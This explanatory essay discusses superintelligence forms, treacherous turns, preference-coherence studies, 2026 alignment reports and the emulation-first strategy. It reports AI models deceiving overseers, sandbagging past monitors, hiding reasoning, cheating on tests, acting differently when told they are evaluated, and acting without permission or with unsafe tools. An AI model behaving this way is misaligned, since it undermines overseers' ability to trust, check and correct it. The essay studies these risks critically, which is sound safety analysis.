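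An AI can behave well in tests without hiding anything, then behave differently once it becomes more capable. Bostrom's example is a system with the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers, be charming and make money. The more capable the system becomes, the more it pleases the sponsor, until it works out that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. A perfect lie detector would have found nothing before then, because the AI had not yet thought of the plan.

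Bostrom also describes an AI that doesn't mind being switched off, because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose to convince them that they had learned something important and could trust the next system more.

Some researchers expect a "sordid stumble" instead, in which an AI with bad goals gives itself away before it has learned to conceal them, much as children lie badly before they learn to lie well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this pattern, since they were able to break into a company's systems but were still discovered. However, *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, points out that many different tasks reward general capability, while relatively few reward having exactly human goals. An AI's capability could therefore improve quickly while its goals remained slightly wrong in ways that never showed.

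A stumble also helps only if people respond to it well. If developers train a system until the bad behaviour disappears from their tests, they may have corrected its goals or just taught it to recognise the tests.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

A system can't plan a treacherous turn unless it has fairly stable preferences about the future. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have stable preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options in case a model tended to answer "A" regardless of which option it stood for.

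They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

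A utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' preferences also contained fewer cycles, such as choosing a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a violin and a violin over a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of such triples, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible results. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

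Preferences can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to having their values changed. But they tended to dislike outcomes that would give them coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. They moderately liked other kinds of power, and this did not change with size.

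The figure for lives is less reliable than it sounds. The researchers assumed that the utility of N lives is a·ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, the number of one country's lives that equals one of the other's is e raised to the difference in b divided by a, so a difference of 2.3a produces a ratio of about ten. The same formula implies that saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 is worth no more than saving two instead of one, which is a strange view to hold. The models also had to pick a letter for each answer, so a single answer could not show that a model weighted all lives equally.

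The result about changing values is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues asked how much a model would dislike a future in which it preferred the worse of two outcomes. A model that wants people to be healthy should dislike a future in which it wants them to be ill. So strong dislike could come from a system that guards its goals against correction or from one that cares about people. The researchers say the result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

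Larger models' preferences also became more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on overlapping data. If they are right, the models aren't discovering better values as they become more intelligent, and a superintelligence trained on different data might not develop the same values.

### Do their failures become more systematic?

Hägele and colleagues studied what happens when models fail. A system could fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it could be a "hot mess" whose failures don't serve any goal. They separated the two statistically:

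error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a man weighs 70 kg. One set of scales always shows 73, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Another shows 67 half the time and 73 the other half. Its readings average 70, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. Both sets have the same average squared error of 9.

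The researchers gave each model the same questions, usually at least 30 times each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. This held even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation.

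Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent or more so, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

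Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a bad goal. If so, Bostrom's treacherous turn would be less likely. But error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both variance and consistent error fall. If a small model has a total error of 40, of which 10 is variance, its error-incoherence is 25%. If a large model has a total error of 10, of which 6 is variance, its error-incoherence is 60%. The large model is more incoherent by this measure, although its consistent error is 4 and the small model's is 30.

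Questions that are hard for a 32-billion-parameter model might be trivial for a superintelligence, and the results for easy questions suggest that its failures on them would be more consistent. It could also make its answers more consistent by averaging several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues did this with a model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts and the bias did not change. They note that agents usually can't do this with actions, because they can't undo them, but a superintelligence could still think a plan through many times before acting on it.

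Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so developers could hardly have trained the models towards the wrong target. The researchers worry that when developers reward something slightly different from what they want, this difference would come to cause most of the error as models became more capable. The sponsor with electrodes in his brain is an extreme example of such an error.

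The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues looked at long chains of reasoning and action. A model could have clear preferences and still fail to act on them successfully over many steps.

### What developers reported in 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches their intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties in a model that outperforms its predecessor at programming, mathematics and science. A higher risk rating doesn't necessarily mean worse values, since a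 more capable model with the same values could do more damage.

OpenAI's reports show a less consistent pattern. The table draws on OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and on Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* and thezvi for the next two versions.

| Model and comparison | Better or unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|
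| GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 programming tasks | Harder to monitor through its written reasoning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, compared with its predecessor | Better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing | Less reliable at staying within its authority and at explaining what it had done |
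| GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Similar results on most alignment tests | More signs of recognising tests, and better at evading monitors in some of them |

Astra is harder to monitor because it has better control over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI checks this reasoning for bad intentions, but Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without their monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

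According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after tests in which it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Jain's example was that people want an agent to push through obstacles but also to stop at the ones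 they put there deliberately. The tests are clear evidence that a model can become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because the fault seems to lie in the model's persistence.

In all these cases, developers were reporting on their own models. They choose the tests, decide what to publish, and profit if customers trust the results. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is more convincing than its praise for one, because shelving it meant giving up a launch.

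Outside tests don't settle the matter, because two models that cheat equally often in one set of tests can differ by a factor of about three in another. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan, which has also worked with OpenAI on testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra cheated to get a higher score 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 in a different set of tests.

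### When models recognise a test

OpenAI's most striking evidence for Astra's good conduct came from a test that gave models a chance to cheat. OpenAI took some very difficult hacking problems, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and put a second flag in the software that ran the test, where a model could cheat by taking it. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, Sol tried to take the second flag most of the time and Astra never did. But in at least half of its attempts, Astra reasoned about how somebody would grade it.

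This makes the result much less informative, for the reason the 99% calculation gives, but it doesn't show that Astra would have cheated otherwise. A student who thinks about the examiner may still be honest. OpenAI accepts part of the criticism, and its revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

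The experiment by peralice is more direct. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may cheat less when it is told that its behaviour is being measured. A more innocent explanation is that the sentence reminded the model that people would object to cheating. peralice calls the results very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work.

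Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. These models are nowhere near able to carry out a treacherous turn, but recognising tests is one of the abilities that would require, and it seems to improve with the others.

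### Why current models are an imperfect guide

Better models differ from worse ones in their training as well as their intelligence. OpenAI says that Astra's improvements in alignment came from changes at every stage, from the composition of its training data to the way it graded the model's work. If Astra does behave better than Sol, the reason may be those changes rather than greater intelligence. The Qwen3 experiments avoid much of this problem because the models have the same design and differ mainly in size, but they measured consistency on set questions, which is weak evidence of what the models value.

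The gains also mix Bostrom's three forms. A model may do better because it thinks for longer, because several copies work on the problem, or because it has learned a better way to think. Only the last is clearly an improvement in quality. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, an exam of academic knowledge. A model that improves from 60% to 90% can answer more questions that someone could already answer. An exam written by people could not measure how far a quality superintelligence surpassed them.

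Current models are also uneven in a way that a superintelligence, by definition, would not be. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology, such as overestimating how original a small change to existing work was. He tentatively agrees with the company that the risk from misalignment remains low, but that judgement rests partly on limitations that a quality superintelligence would not have.

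Today's models learn largely from human writing, which is full of people disapproving of tyranny, theft and murder. The larger models' preference against coercive power may come from that writing. A quality superintelligence that had learned mainly from its own experiments might understand that disapproval perfectly but have no reason to share it.

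## Does it matter which form comes first?

An emulation of an engineer might never understand some problem in physics, however fast it ran, but it could spend its time designing a mind that would. Bostrom calls what a system can do by building other systems its indirect reach. All three forms have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. People have it too, if they will eventually build any form of superintelligence. But Bostrom expects any of the three forms to build the others sooner than we could build one, so the forms are still closer to one another than we are to them.

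This makes the order of arrival fairly unimportant for what superintelligence could eventually do. For values, the form of the first superintelligence may hardly matter, because something better will soon replace it, or it may matter enormously, because the first superintelligence will design its replacement and could decide what the replacement wants.

### Passing goals to a successor

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that an intelligence explosion would be a chain of systems, each building its successor. Whether the original goals survive depends on whether each builder wants to pass on its goals and is able to.

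Most builders would want to pass on their goals. Suppose a superintelligence wants to protect forests and could design a smarter machine. If it can give the machine the same goal, the forests will be safer. If it can't, the machine might clear them to make room for solar panels, and the superintelligence would do better not to build it. So a careful builder that couldn't pass on its goals would have a strong reason to stay in charge. The view that the first form will soon be replaced by something with unrelated goals therefore depends on the builder being careless, overconfident or afraid of being overtaken by a rival. This is plausible, since human developers build systems whose goals they can't be sure of, partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

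The view that the first form shapes everything after it assumes that a superintelligence can reliably pass on its goals to the successor it builds, which human developers can't yet do with the AI they build. The first form's influence could easily be only partial. Suppose, with invented figures, that one possible first mind has an 80% chance of having human-compatible values and another has a 50% chance. Whichever arrives first starts a chain of ten successors. If every builder passes on its goals perfectly, the last successor has an 80% or a 50% chance of good values. If each builder succeeds only 90% of the time, and every failure produces goals that people can't live with, the chances fall to 28% and 17%.

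Unreliable builders reduce the advantage of a good start from 30 percentage points to about 10, but they leave people worse off whichever mind comes first. The example assumes that a builder's mistake never produces a kind successor. A cruel builder might make such a mistake, but there are probably far more ways to get a cruel goal wrong that don't lead to kindness.

The forms may also differ in how well they pass on goals. An emulation can give its goals to an exact copy of itself, but to give them to a smarter mind of a new design, it would have to solve the same problem as human developers, though with more time to think. A loose collective would have to agree on which goals to pass on, and the few members who did the design work might quietly put in their own. A quality superintelligence would probably be best at building a successor with exactly the goals it intended. That ability is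 a risk as well as a benefit, because its goals would then be likely to last longest and would be the hardest for people to check.

An emulation might instead make itself smarter through experiments like the ones Shulman describes. It would change thousands of copies at random, keep the ones that reasoned best and repeat the process. An emulation willing to create so many broken versions of itself may not have been very gentle to begin with. The resulting mind could have partly corrupted human values, and it might leave people alive in a world much worse than they would have chosen. Since people are capable of malice, the outcome could also be worse than extinction. Long pauses between rounds would help if no rival was hurrying the emulation, because the smarter copies could look for a safer way to continue.

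The first mind will also build other minds, so it should have knowledge of AI as well as kindness. A kind doctor who knew nothing about AI might design a successor that wasn't kind. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first person emulated be experienced in AI research and understand its dangers, since the most important early task would be to develop safeguards for humanity. It also considers emulating a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaves badly.

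### The case for reaching emulation first

Some researchers have concluded that people should try to build emulations before other kinds of advanced AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of emulation with that of AI designed from scratch and AI loosely based on the brain. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Eth thinks emulation is probably the best path to safe AI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral. The review adds that an emulation might not stay as moral as the original person, since its surroundings and abilities would be so different.

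*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) credits Bostrom with three reasons for thinking that emulation is safer. He discusses three such reasons, but he calls them "putative" and doubts each one. One is that an emulation would inherit human motives, but an imperfect copy might not, and human motives may not be good enough anyway.

Another is that people understand the strengths and weaknesses of human minds. Bostrom replies that knowing what a person can do now doesn't tell us how she would respond to changes meant to make her smarter. Competent programmers might design an AI whose response to such changes is easier to understand than that of a brain, which nobody designed to be understood.

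The remaining reason is that emulation might lead to superintelligence more slowly. Emulating a brain would probably take more computing power than running a well-designed AI of similar ability, so there might be less spare hardware for a sudden expansion. Emulations might also surpass people only in speed and numbers, without becoming much better thinkers. But Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect a slower change, and it could lead to conflict by giving several rivals time to catch up. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's guide to this part of the book, suggests that progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt. For example, a model of nine-tenths of a brain might be useless, and adding the last tenth might turn it into a working person.

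*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulation only has to be safer than the alternatives to be worth pursuing. That is the right comparison, but people who reached emulation first would still have to face the alternatives later.

### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom expects mature AI to be more powerful than emulation. For example, copies of an AI program could transfer skills directly to one another, while emulated people would have to explain them in words. So even if emulation came first, somebody would probably go on to build AI, and people would have to survive both transitions. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe in the emulation transition, and p₂ is the chance of catastrophe in the AI transition for a world that has survived the first, the total risk is

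p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂.

The figures in the table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Path | Risk from emulation | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | none | 30% | 30% |
| Emulation, then much safer AI | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Emulation, then slightly safer AI | 10% | 25% | 32.5% |

Developing emulation first carries its own 10% risk, so it lowers the total risk only if it cuts the later AI risk from 30% to below about 22%, a reduction of slightly more than a quarter.

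The result also depends on how dangerous AI would be without emulation. In the last row, emulation reduces the AI risk by a sixth, but the total risk still rises. If the risk from AI alone were 60%, the same reduction would bring it to 50%, and the total with emulation would be 55%, making emulation the safer path. This fits Bostrom's conclusion that emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about our ability to handle AI ourselves. He thinks it would probably make the AI transition safer, but finds it very unclear whether it would reduce the total risk.

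Emulations could make the AI transition safer partly because they would be closer to the AI's level. They would be faster and more numerous than biological people, and so perhaps better able to control the AI. Bostrom gives this argument little weight because the AI could still be far ahead of them.

He also imagines a project that builds emulations six months before anyone else. If the emulations ran at 100,000 times human speed, they would have 50,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI safely before they had any competition. But a single team's goals might change over that much time.

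Bostrom notes that the team could save time by making many copies of its members. A thousand copies working for 50 subjective years each would also do 50,000 years of work, and finish in under five hours. None of them would live long enough to change more than an ordinary person does. This would work only if the problem could be divided among a thousand researchers. The six-month lead would be useless or harmful if the first emulations weren't patient, cooperative and concerned about safety.

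### Brain-inspired AI along the way

Research towards emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which resembles a brain in some ways but is not a copy of anyone's. Engineers who learned how parts of the brain work could use its methods to build such a system. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to arrive before even a crude emulation is possible, and crude, distorted emulations to come before faithful ones.

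Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI would probably be less safe than AI designed from scratch. To build a mind from scratch, engineers would need to understand fairly well how it worked, but they could copy a mechanism from the brain without understanding it. Copying the mechanism would not automatically give the AI human motives. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) likewise warns that such an AI could think like a human without having human motivations, which might make it harder to give it safe goals.

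*AGI Safety Literature Review* also describes a more favourable view, in which people's extensive knowledge of human drives might let them predict the dangers of a mind built like ours and train it accordingly. This seems reasonable if engineers copy those drives, but much less so if they copy only the parts of the brain that recognise objects and make plans, which companies would presumably pay for first.

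*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true emulation would be a great help to humanity, but that solving only 5% to 95% of the problems involved would be quite bad, because the results would mainly speed up AI. Its author thinks that any research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in this range than to finish.

Suppose, using the invented figures, that an effort to build emulations leads to a total risk of 28% if it succeeds, but produces neuromorphic AI with a 40% risk if it doesn't. Not pursuing emulation and accepting the 30% risk from AI would be safer unless the effort had at least an 83% chance of success, which would be hard to justify for most research programmes this difficult.

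Supporters of emulation could try to limit the spillover into AI research. Bostrom suggests funding better brain scanning rather than better models of neurons, because scanning probably helps AI less. Easier scanning would also make the early emulations more likely to come from many different people, so less would depend on the character of a few. But scans might help AI more than he supposed. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes "embodied digital twins", simulations of the brain and body that learn by imitating recorded brain activity and behaviour. A project that spent decades collecting such recordings would also have excellent data for training minds that weren't copies of any particular person.

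### Is emulation likely to come first?

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave emulation about a 50% chance of arriving by 2064. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) were less hopeful. They thought emulation would not arrive soon and might never arrive. If it did, they thought it would probably be in the distant future or after AI had reached human-level generality. One of them noted that parts of the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, had fallen short of their ambitious goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a workshop that rated emulation as neuroscience's potentially most useful contribution to AI safety, but also its least feasible.

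Bostrom points out that extra effort on emulation would change the order only if the two technologies would otherwise arrive at nearly the same time. That now looks unlikely without help from AI, but *Futures with Digital Minds* suggests that AI could speed up emulation. People might therefore use a capable AI to build emulations before anyone built a superintelligence. They would be relying on that AI to build the emulations faithfully, so its goals would matter before the emulations' goals did.

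People could also improve themselves before building any superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that better networks and organisations might eventually make humanity a weak collective superintelligence, though he expects them mostly to help people solve other problems. Smarter people would also build AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare. That would be a serious loss if people had to learn from experience, as they might to stop fighting wars. But Bostrom thinks that controlling a superintelligence depends more on foresight and theoretical insight than on experience, because nobody can practise on one first. He therefore tentatively favours making people smarter.

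### Systems that combine the forms

The AI systems that companies run do not fit neatly into any one form. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described where they might lead. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that could work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

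Amodei's country is like a small, very fast MegaEarth. It is fast and collective in Bostrom's terms, but whether it has quality superintelligence is less clear, since being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner might not be enough.

By September 2026, Anthropic's figure was about 30,000 agents running at once. If each worked around the clock at ten times human speed, a speed chosen only for illustration, together they would put in as many hours as about 1.3 million full-time workers. They might not achieve as much, since agents running on the same model may repeat one another's work and mistakes.

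A company can also make the whole group more capable by replacing the model its agents run on. A human organisation improves more gradually, by training or hiring people, and its older members may notice if the newcomers behave badly. If a new model has worse values than the old one, every agent changes on the same day, and none of the old members remain to object.

Emulations would probably combine the forms too, since the superorganisms that Shulman describes could run on fast hardware.

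Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that any artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take all three of Bostrom's forms. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that AI would therefore become superintelligent suddenly. This conclusion depends on his definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to learn anything that any other agent could learn. People can't do that, so he treats human-level AI as something less than AGI. A system that met his definition would plainly be superintelligent, but the definition doesn't imply that getting from human-level AI to AGI would be quick, so the change could still be slow. His more modest claim, that sufficiently general software could be fast, numerous and very clever at the same time, seems right.

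### What developers can still choose

If a single system has all three advantages, classifying it by form won't reveal much about its final goals. All 30,000 agents might run on one model, and the goals that model learned in training would be the same however fast it ran and however many copies there were. A group of agents might still behave differently from a single agent, but people would have to test the group to find out.

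The mix of advantages matters more for correction, because the difficulties multiply. Suppose one reviewer can check the work of one person, and 30,000 agents each produce as much as ten people. Checking everything would take 300,000 reviewers. If the agents' work were also so clever that each page took three times as long to follow, it would take 900,000. Halving any one of the number of agents, their speed or the time needed to follow each page would halve the number of reviewers needed.

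Developers can slow a system down or switch off half its copies in an afternoon. Making a trained model less perceptive is harder, although they can go back to an older one. With the same computing power, they could also run many modest models in narrow roles, as Drexler recommends, instead of a few very capable ones. If people doubt a system's values, it seems safer if its power comes from speed and numbers rather than quality, because people could reduce that power quickly and would have a better chance of understanding what the system had done. That advantage would disappear if the system could prevent them from slowing it down.

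Developers could also keep people in the collective, but Yampolskiy doubts that this would last. He argues that a person working with a much more capable AI would become a bottleneck, and that the AI would eventually work without the person, officially or in practice. A company could insist on human approval for every important decision, but the delay would put it at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't do the same.

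The original developers don't always choose the form, either. If a company publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, anyone with enough hardware can run as many copies as they like. And if the agents design the next system, they may choose a different mix of forms. Even if a developer carefully built a slow, loose collective of modest minds, that collective could design a single, highly intelligent one, unless people still had to approve what it built.
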